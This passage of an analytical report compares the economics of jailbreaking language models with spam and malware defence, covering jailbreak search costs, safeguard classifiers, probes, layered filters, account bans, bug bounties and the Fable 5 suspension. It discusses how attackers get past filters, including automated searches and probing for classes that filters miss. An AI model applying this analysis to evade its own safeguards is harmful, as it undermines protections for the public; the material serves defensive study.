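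Configuration also made a large difference. When Cisco's testers switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers, the success rate in conversations fell from 88% to about 43%. A tester who names only the model, and not its settings, may therefore be reporting a success rate for a configuration that many customers don't use.

### A search cost is not a price

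Customers paid CAPTCHA-solving services about a dollar per thousand answers. FAR.AI's $58 is instead an estimate of what someone with FAR.AI's software would spend on access to the model before finding a universal jailbreak. It excludes the cost of writing the software and the time of the people who run it.

The market price of a jailbreak could be much lower than the cost of finding it, since a seller can sell the same jailbreak repeatedly. Someone who spends $1,050 on a search and finds 100 customers needs only $10.50 from each to break even. But each customer makes it more likely that the provider will notice the jailbreak and block it, so a seller might prefer a few customers at a higher price. Buyers who lack the skill to search would also pay more than a search costs an expert. As with software flaws, the price would therefore be a poor guide to how hard jailbreaks are to find.

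Search costs are still useful for comparing systems tested in the same way, and for estimating how much a patient attacker could save by changing targets. If two models are equally good at a task, but one costs $14,000 to jailbreak and the other costs $58, an attacker will try the cheaper one. A developer that makes its own model more expensive to jailbreak may therefore divert attacks to other models instead of preventing them.

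### Attack and defence measured in computation

Researchers have also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) included spam classification among the tasks in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, so part of their study is a version of Lowd and Meek's experiment with a language model as the filter. They attacked each model, added the attacked messages to its training data, retrained it and repeated the process. They then measured how much computation an attacker needed to fool the model 2% of the time.

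Their results roughly follow

*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*,

where *D* is the computation the defender spends on this training, *A* is the computation the attacker needs, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *s* is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic scales. For every model size they studied, it was less than one.

If the slope is 0.5, a defender who spends four times as much on training only doubles what the attacker must spend to succeed as often. An attacker who also quadruples his spending therefore succeeds more often than before. If the slope were one and both sides increased their spending by the same factor, the attacker's success rate would stay the same, and with a slope above one it would fall.

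A slope below one is less discouraging than it may sound, because it describes how costs change, not how large they are. The constant *k* could be so high that no attacker can afford to start. In these experiments, the defender trained once, while the attacker had to search again for every message. An attacker trying to get a million spam messages past the filter could therefore spend far more in total than the defender. A universal jailbreak can be reused, which removes much of the defender's advantage.

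Training can also take far less computation than building a model. In one spam experiment, training cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10% with a hundred-thousandth of the computation originally used to build the model. But the attacker had put his added text at the end of the message during training, and when he moved it to the beginning, none of the models was reliably protected.

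Before this training, larger models did not consistently resist attacks better. On the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against one model than against another a fiftieth of its size. After training, larger models did better by comparison, and the attacker's advantage shrank as size increased. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but they are extrapolating from models with at most about 12 billion parameters. They also studied only one kind of defence, whereas a provider of a hosted model can combine several, and most of their tasks had only two possible answers.

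### What an average success rate hides

Most jailbreak studies report how many attacks succeed within a fixed number of tries. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that this can hide large differences in how much computation an attack needs. If one model complies at once and another on the tenth try, a test that allows ten tries reports a 100% attack success rate for both. They propose counting the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, such as 50%.

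Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to jailbreak small open-weight models of different sizes, up to eight billion parameters. One attack used the model's parameters to search for effective text, and another chose from a short list of ready-made templates. Between the smallest and largest versions of one model family, the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for the search but only 2.8-fold for the templates. They conclude that size protects models well against attacks that need a lot of computation but poorly against those that need little.

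Part of the contrast comes from counting computation rather than attempts. The largest model was about 15 times the size of the smallest, so running it once took about 15 times as much computation. The search ran the target model more than a hundred times at each step, so the difference in model size accounts for most of the 20-fold increase. The template attack ran the target once at each step, along with a separate scoring model whose size never changed, so the target's size had less effect on the total. The figures therefore don't show that jailbreaking the largest model took 20 times as many attempts.

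Even the higher costs were small. The slowest searches took about ten hours on one processor for 200 requests, or about three minutes each. If the processor costs a dollar an hour, that is five cents per request. A 20-fold increase matters little to an attacker who values a success at $100.

Averages can also hide the subjects on which a model is easiest to jailbreak. For a model with extra safety training, harassment requests took the most computation, about five times as much as cybercrime requests, which took the least. For cybercrime and for chemical and biological weapons, the template attack gained more from each unit of computation than it had before the extra training. AISI found that commercial systems were also uneven, though biological misuse was among their best-defended subjects. An attacker cares about the effort needed to get the help he wants, so a provider has to report that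 effort for each subject separately.

### What does the attacker get?

A more expensive jailbreak might also produce worse answers. Complicated jailbreaks can distract a model from the question, and earlier researchers called the resulting loss of accuracy a jailbreak tax. This tax reduces *V*, the value of a success in the break-even condition, so a provider could benefit from forcing attackers to use complicated methods even if those methods still worked.

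In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether this holds for stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, many from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, to five Claude models. The models then answered multiple-choice questions from five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost only 7.7% when it had as much time as possible to reason.

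Stronger models coped better largely because they could understand disguised requests that confused the weaker ones. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outperformed Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every test. An attacker may therefore get more from a jailbroken strong model than from a weaker model that answers freely.

The loss was greater on questions that required more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 12.0% on the test that relied most on recall and 21.8% on the one that required the most reasoning. In a preliminary trial of a longer task, the average loss for a version of Opus 4.6 was 40%. Real misuse often involves long tasks, so the multiple-choice results may understate the loss. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the one that worked best for each jailbreak and test. A real attacker doesn't know the correct answers, so they couldn't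 pick the best way of asking as reliably.

Skill made more difference than these averages show. On the three models that Anthropic protects with safeguard classifiers, most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier. Some complicated ones did so 52 to 92% of the time, but the model's score then fell by about a third. The exception was an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which got past the classifier with 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and lowered the models' scores by less than 5%. FAR.AI left it and other adaptive methods out of its test.

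A jailbreak tax still affects attackers who rely on complicated disguises, but a well-resourced attacker can avoid nearly all of it. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe. Their results cover only Anthropic's models, though Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that its own classifiers could fail this way.

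The value of a jailbreak also depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The scheme gives a jailbreak zero to three points for each of four qualities: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Help that an attacker could get from existing tools earns no points for capability. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline adds little, because black-market services already sell such attacks.

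The scheme adds the points together but uses the capability score to cap the final rating. Without this cap, an easy jailbreak that gave the attacker nothing useful could receive a moderately serious rating. Version 1.0 was open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advised against relying on it before then.

### Automated search on both sides

OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, the searches cost about $1 million, or roughly 75 times FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000.

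Such spending can make sense for a provider because it protects every user of the model. If 100 million people use it, $1 million is one cent per person. The provider can also search for jailbreaks before release and retrain its filters on what it finds. Peng and colleagues showed that retraining a filter on one example can be enough to block most variants of the same class. OpenAI says it also keeps searching after release, and reproduces, fixes and retests the jailbreaks that outsiders report.

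Attackers can also automate their work, using software that tries many inputs and builds on the most promising ones. They need only one success, and they can begin after the provider has finished training its defences. But a provider can watch for the unusual traffic that a long search produces and close the accounts behind it, much as website operators learned to spot CAPTCHA-solving programs by their repeated failures. Attackers then have to pay for new accounts as well as for the search.

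The number of GPU-hours measures OpenAI's effort, and would be the same whether the search found a thousand jailbreaks or none. A provider could show that its automated testing is making jailbreaks more expensive by reporting how many GPU-hours the same search software takes per new jailbreak before and after each round of fixes.

Independent tests have begun to cover newer models. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for developers, launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026 and says it pays for the tracker's evaluations itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. This fits AISI's experience that a determined expert eventually gets through, though the article gives no estimate of what that pressure would cost.

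The tracker's prompt injection figures are closer to a measure of effort, because they count successes within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time, while Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3%. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 650 attempts on average against Gemini and about six against Nemotron. Real attacks vary in strength, so these are only rough guides.

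## Which defences carry over to language models?

Jailbreaking has recently become harder, mostly because of safeguards that providers put around their models. Four of these practices have clear precedents in the defences against spam, malware and bots: classifiers that a provider can update separately, several layers of checks, records of how each account behaves, and the constant collection of new attacks. They differ in whether they stop one variant of an attack, a whole class of attacks or a particular attacker, and in how much they inconvenience other users.

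### Classifiers trained from written rules

Antivirus companies could send out new signatures without asking customers to replace their computers. Similarly, the provider of a language model can retrain a separate safeguard classifier without changing the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such classifiers from a "constitution", which lists in ordinary English what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests writes example questions and answers for both lists. Other software then translates and rewords the examples and adds known kinds of jailbreak.

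The researchers trained two classifiers on this material, mixed with ordinary harmless text. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it, repeatedly estimating whether the full answer will be harmful so that it can stop a harmful one partway. Because the rules describe a subject rather than a trick, the classifiers are meant to catch a whole class of attacks. If a new danger appears, the provider can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

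Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively took part. They were offered up to $15,000 per report for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained all ten answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict for a real product.

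A more practical version was tested only against automated attacks. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks about chemical weapons, including kinds it had not seen in training, from 86% to less than 5%. It raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The system tested for thousands of hours is therefore not the one with the low refusal rate. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty for the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

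A year later, in the successor paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the original pair of classifiers when the prompt and the answer looked harmless separately but not together. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to screen most of the traffic with less.

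Their solution was a probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to an exchange classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

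| System | Added computation (first system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

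A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The final system had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, a rate nearly four times lower than the first system's, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties and questions also changed over the course of testing. The evidence that the final system is cheaper is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

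In about 1,700 hours of work, participants in the final system's bounty found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Participants in the bounty for the system in the third row found none either, but experts working outside that bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty turns up a universal jailbreak may therefore depend more on who takes part than on the strength of the defence.

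Legitimate users are now rarely refused on average. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of the older design, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Refusals are also spread unevenly. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for harmless chemistry questions, so chemists are affected more than people asking for recipes.

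### Google's probes for Gemini

Google faced a harder problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google has since put into Gemini. These probes monitor only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's also monitor the answer.

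The simplest probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because one harmful request barely changes the average when it accompanies hundreds of pages of ordinary code. The researchers chose a design that scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. It missed 3%, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much.

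The chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. Even the lower rate is too high for automatic refusals. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks, and at the lower rate the probe would also flag roughly 7,000 harmless prompts. It missed 8.6% of short, undisguised attacks, so it would catch about 91 of the 100, and only about one flagged prompt in 78 would be an attack.

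Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

Probes resemble the antivirus emulators that watched what code did instead of what it looked like. Anthropic says attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final answer. That is plausible, but Google's probes still missed many newly written attacks, so reading activations alone does not stop an attacker from disguising a request.

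### When are two filters better than one?

Suppose that two filters each miss 5% of attacks, and either one can block a prompt. If their failures are independent, only 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of attacks get past both. An attacker then needs 400 attempts on average instead of 20. If the filters fail on exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 5% still get through. Between these extremes, the share that gets past both is

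0.25% + ρ × 4.75%,

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 gives 1.2%, nearly five times as many as independence would. The attacker would need about 83 attempts.

Adding a second filter increases false positives. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless prompts and their errors are independent, together they block almost 2%, because they rarely block the same harmless prompt. The independence that makes layered filters harder to get past therefore also makes them more annoying for innocent users.

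Layered defences worked well in Sharma and colleagues' tests. When they replayed a sample of their testers' prompts, 14% succeeded against a model with only its refusal training. Adding a prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The answer classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier.

OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.6 suggest much more overlap. Its monitoring system checks both prompts and answers, and OpenAI tested it on deliberately difficult examples.

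| Subject | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the answer | Caught overall | Expected overall if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The figures in the last column are calculated on the assumption that "overall" means at least one check caught the example. On that assumption, checking prompts as well as answers raised the share of cybersecurity examples caught by less than one percentage point. This isn't surprising, since the same system checks both, and a request that is ambiguous in the prompt is often still ambiguous in the answer.

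Providers can try to make their defences less likely to fail on the same attacks. OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues found that giving the filters different kinds of information also helps. On about 7,000 exchanges from their testers, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all three had learned from the same kind of examples. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. They chose the weights for combining the scores that worked best on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

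*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of filters. They ran ten published attack methods against seven language models and checked the prompts and answers with six filters. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. Nearly every attack method could be detected by at least one filter, including methods that succeeded more than 90% of the time against a model without filters.

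This result is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the six, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request. The other five wrongly flagged between 5% and 14% of them. LlamaGuard had perhaps the best balance, catching 96% of the undisguised harmful requests and wrongly flagging 6% of the harmless ones.

The results for individual attacks are more useful because they show that the filters have different weaknesses. When the target was GPT-4 Turbo, a filter called GradSafe let through all the prompts from one attack method but only 3% from a second, which worked over several messages. Another filter, InjecGuard, let through none from the first method and 52% from the second. A provider that blocked whatever either filter flagged would have let through at most 3% from each method. It would also have blocked between 12% and 18% of harmless requests, judging by the filters' separate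 error rates.

Xin and colleagues point out that most of these attacks were designed to fool a model, not to evade a filter. An attacker who knows about both filters would look for prompts that both miss. If one prompt in 400 gets past both and he can reuse it, he has to make the 400 attempts only once. Layers therefore stop any variant that at least one of them recognises, but they stop a whole class of attacks only if some layer can detect what those attacks have in common.

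At Anthropic and Google, the second check receives only what the first flags, so any attack the first misses gets through. If the first misses 1% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives, 5.95% get through, slightly worse than using the second alone. But the arrangement reduces computation and false positives. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so about 99% of the escalated exchanges still went ahead. In Anthropic's tests, the combined scores were also accurate enough to more than make up for the attacks missed at the first stage.

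### Judging the account as well as the prompt

Mail providers judge a message partly by its sender's record, and the provider of a hosted model can likewise judge a request partly by the account's history. A question about a software flaw may be innocent, but it is less likely to be if the same account has made fifty attempts to turn flaws into working attacks.

When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI's monitoring systems send it for closer automated review, and sometimes for human review. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, block its requests more strictly, ask the user to apply for verified access, restrict some abilities or ban the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

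These measures act on the attacker, whichever variant of a jailbreak he uses. OpenAI argues that they matter because serious misuse takes many steps. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need help repeatedly, and frequent refusals or bans would slow him down.

How much a ban costs an attacker depends on how easily he can return. OpenAI's system card does not report what share of banned users come back, but the tests of Anthropic's final system allow a rough calculation. Testers made about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at the average pace. If a provider closed each account after 100 blocked attempts and nearly all the attempts failed, the successful tester would have used about 34 accounts, which would cost $340 at $10 each. But all the testers together would have used nearly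 2,000 accounts, at a cost of about $20,000, and an attacker cannot know in advance whether he will be the one who succeeds.

Rate limits slow an attacker down rather than raising his expenses. A limit of 100 attempts a day would stretch the successful search from 30 hours to 34 days, unless the attacker ran several accounts at once. Bans and rate limits both work best against a search, because it produces many failures. Once an attacker has a jailbreak that the monitoring system misses, his account shows no sign of abuse. Bans therefore share some of the weaknesses of the filters that trigger them, although a later review of many conversations may reveal a pattern that no single message shows.

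Honest users can lose their accounts too. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges at random, so that a regular user with 2,000 exchanges a year can expect one false flag. A provider that banned people after one flag would ban 63% of such users within a year, compared with about 0.4% if it waited for five. But a toxicologist with the same number of exchanges, whose legitimate questions trigger the filter 1% of the time, could expect 20 flags a year and would almost certainly be banned under either rule. OpenAI accepts that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in subjects where the same knowledge can help or harm.

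OpenAI offers verified access for people like the toxicologist. It has one programme for biology, open to organisations it has vetted, and another for cybersecurity, where individuals can also apply by proving their identity. Members get help that OpenAI refuses other users, but it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. As in the earlier spam example, the prior odds matter. Verification lowers the prior odds of misuse, so the same question looks less suspicious.

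A verified account is also worth more to a thief, just as spammers valued hijacked accounts with good reputations. OpenAI requires individual members of the cybersecurity programme to turn on stronger account protection or lose access to its most capable models for this work. Legitimate users have to complete paperwork and give up some privacy. Independent researchers, students and people in countries that OpenAI considers high-risk may find it hardest to qualify, even if their work is harmless.

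### Paying for new attacks

Spam filters learned from recipients who reported unwanted mail. Someone who jailbreaks a model usually wants the answer and has no reason to report it, so providers have to look for attacks themselves or pay outsiders to find them.

Anthropic's first bounty cost $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. This was cheap, but the testers had limited reasons to persist. They earned the reward for an answer once it was half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and Sharma and colleagues say that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Many of the best reports exploited the automated grading, for example with very long answers that scored points but were of little use. The bounty also revealed that the surrounding software sometimes released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had detected harmful content, a fault that testing the classifier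 alone would have missed.

Finding an attack helps only if the provider can fix the weakness it exploits. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search that found a jailbreak with which the model solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite all the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak. Four private testing companies also spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

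AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours, whereas FAR.AI found none using fixed attacks. AISI worked with OpenAI while the safeguards were still changing, and its testers could see the monitoring system's reasoning and its verdict on each attempt, which a criminal cannot. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. This suggests that at least some of the fixes blocked particular variants of a jailbreak but not the whole class.

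Retraining can do better, as Peng and colleagues showed when they trained a filter on many imitations of each new jailbreak. But a provider that tests only against attacks it already knows will overestimate its progress. If a filter blocks 49 of 50 equally common classes of attack, attacks will succeed 2% of the time in a test that covers all 50 equally. An attacker who can probe the filter will soon find the one class that still works and use only that, so every later attempt will succeed.

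Kramár and colleagues measured a similar gap. Their chosen probe missed 2.4% of requests for help with cyberattacks when the requests were disguised with a list of existing jailbreaks, but 42.5% when a language model rewrote each request in a new way. The model wrote each disguise in a single attempt, without feedback on whether it had worked. A more elaborate version that used such feedback was not significantly better in their tests, though a persistent attacker might be.

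The probe had trained on neither set, so memorising old attacks cannot alone explain the difference. The new disguises may also have been harder to detect for reasons other than their novelty. But the choice of test changed which defence looked best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, missed 8.7% of the existing jailbreaks and 20.7% of the new ones. The probe's miss rate was less than a third of Flash's on the existing jailbreaks but about twice Flash's on the new ones.

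Retraining can also make a filter obstruct legitimate users. If a provider trains it on new attacks without adding harmless requests that resemble them, the filter may learn to block both. Sharma and colleagues found that a detailed list of permitted subjects was essential for keeping false refusals down. Security experts selected and labelled harmless questions that looked like attacks, and Google's researchers trained their probes on them. Providers that collect new attacks therefore also have to keep collecting new examples of legitimate work, particularly from the chemists and security researchers their filters are most likely to obstruct.

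## Where does the comparison with language models fail?

A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand serves an inbox well. Someone who gets 50 spams a day sees one of them about every three weeks and deletes it. The same miss rate could be far too high for a language model that is able to help with a weapon, because an attacker may need only one success and can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

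1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. With 3,000 tries, this rises to 95%.

### When the tries are not independent

One person's tries all depend on the same skill and ideas, so a formula that treats them as independent can be badly wrong. Suppose that one attacker in ten succeeds on 1% of tries and the other nine never succeed. The average is still one success in a thousand tries. But after 1,000 tries each, nearly all the skilled attackers have succeeded and none of the others has, so an attacker picked at random has a 10% chance of success instead of the 63% the formula predicts. A provider that faces many attackers is still at risk, since a group of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one skilled member.

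Results from public competitions suggest that skill at jailbreaking varies widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and that 2.8% of the messages broke the safeguards. People sent about 1,260 messages each on average, so if every message had the same independent chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded. Only 1,179 people (26%) did, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up early. At a 2.8% success rate, someone who sends 25 messages has about a 50% chance of never succeeding.

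Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each refusal. But a provider can ban them before they succeed. Suppose each failed try carries a 1% chance that the provider identifies the attacker and bans him permanently. If one try in a thousand succeeds, he has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before he is banned, however long he keeps trying. If he can return with a new account, the ban only adds to his costs.

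The calculation also assumes that one answer is enough. If a project needs ten answers and each try has a one in a thousand chance of getting one, 1,000 tries produce all ten only about once in nine million cases. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the attacker only has to find it once to use it for every answer.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested how long a determined user needs to get past a chatbot's refusals. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* describes the result, which the GAO published in November 2026. Investigators asked two of the four most-used chatbots for a plan to bomb a crowded place and the other two for a plan to attack the electrical grid. All four refused at first, but each produced a plan the GAO considered viable in under 12 hours. The GAO used the consumer versions available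 that spring, before Fable 5 came out. An attacker with a plan still needs materials and has to avoid the police, but the article points out that most of the other defences against such attacks are unfinished.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 a single reported bypass took Claude Fable 5, one of the best-defended models, off the market. Anthropic had released it on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was open only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

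Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

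*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

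Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Testers inside and outside the company, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any provider at present. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

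David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave most of the government's account. According to The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*, he said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions this request. Sacks added that the partner and the government did consider the jailbreak serious, and that Anthropic itself had described Mythos as a cyberweapon. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that an unnamed senior official told Fox Business the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

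Sacks judged the jailbreak by what the model behind the safeguards could do, while Anthropic judged it by what the model had produced. The evidence on what it produced favours Anthropic, which later gave the exploit task to eight less capable models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and got the same demonstration from all of them. Anthropic ran this test itself, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who heads the company Luta Security and had read Amazon's paper, reached a similar view. She said that some of the flaws were public, that the researchers had planted the rest, and that they needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into working test scripts. She concluded that the finding should never have led to an export control. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes her and agrees that there was no real jailbreak, but still thinks Anthropic should have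 taken the model down.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If the classifier missed a random 1% of attempts, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would block a different one.

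### The safety margin and the severity scale

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately accepts such errors as part of a safety margin, in which its classifiers block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. It had made Fable's margin much wider than that of any earlier model. The margin is meant to ensure that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only harmless requests. Anthropic classifies all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

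Counts of jailbreaks are hard to interpret when a provider blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin. If 90% of blocked requests are harmless, and all are equally easy to unblock, nine out of ten successful bypasses will do no harm. Widening the margin can therefore make a model safer while increasing the number of reported jailbreaks.

In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating is based on the sum of scores for the same four qualities as the Frontier Model Forum's later scheme: added capability, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. If the capability score is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might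 raise it if the provider has no quick fix, or if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the capability score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. Going by Anthropic's account of what Amazon found, the jailbreak in that case would presumably score zero too.

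A scale of this kind would have given Anthropic and the government common terms for discussing a jailbreak, but they probably still would not have agreed quickly. To score added capability, somebody has to test what other models can do, and the review of Amazon's report took about two weeks. The developer also has an interest in a low score. And the scale measures the danger a jailbreak adds to what other models already make possible, not the total danger. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of the protected model will score zero, even though attackers are better equipped.

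### No recipient to complain

If a spammer sends a million copies of a message and one recipient in a thousand reports it, the mail provider gets a thousand labelled examples, often within hours. A jailbreak brings no such reports, because any victim is outside the conversation, may be harmed months later, and usually can't tell that a language model was involved.

Researchers can partly fill this gap. Amazon's researchers reported the Fable bypass although it had harmed nobody, and Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outsiders can submit jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that jailbreak reporting doesn't currently work well, and notes that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.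 Researchers' reports also differ from spam reports in showing what an attacker could do rather than what attackers are doing.

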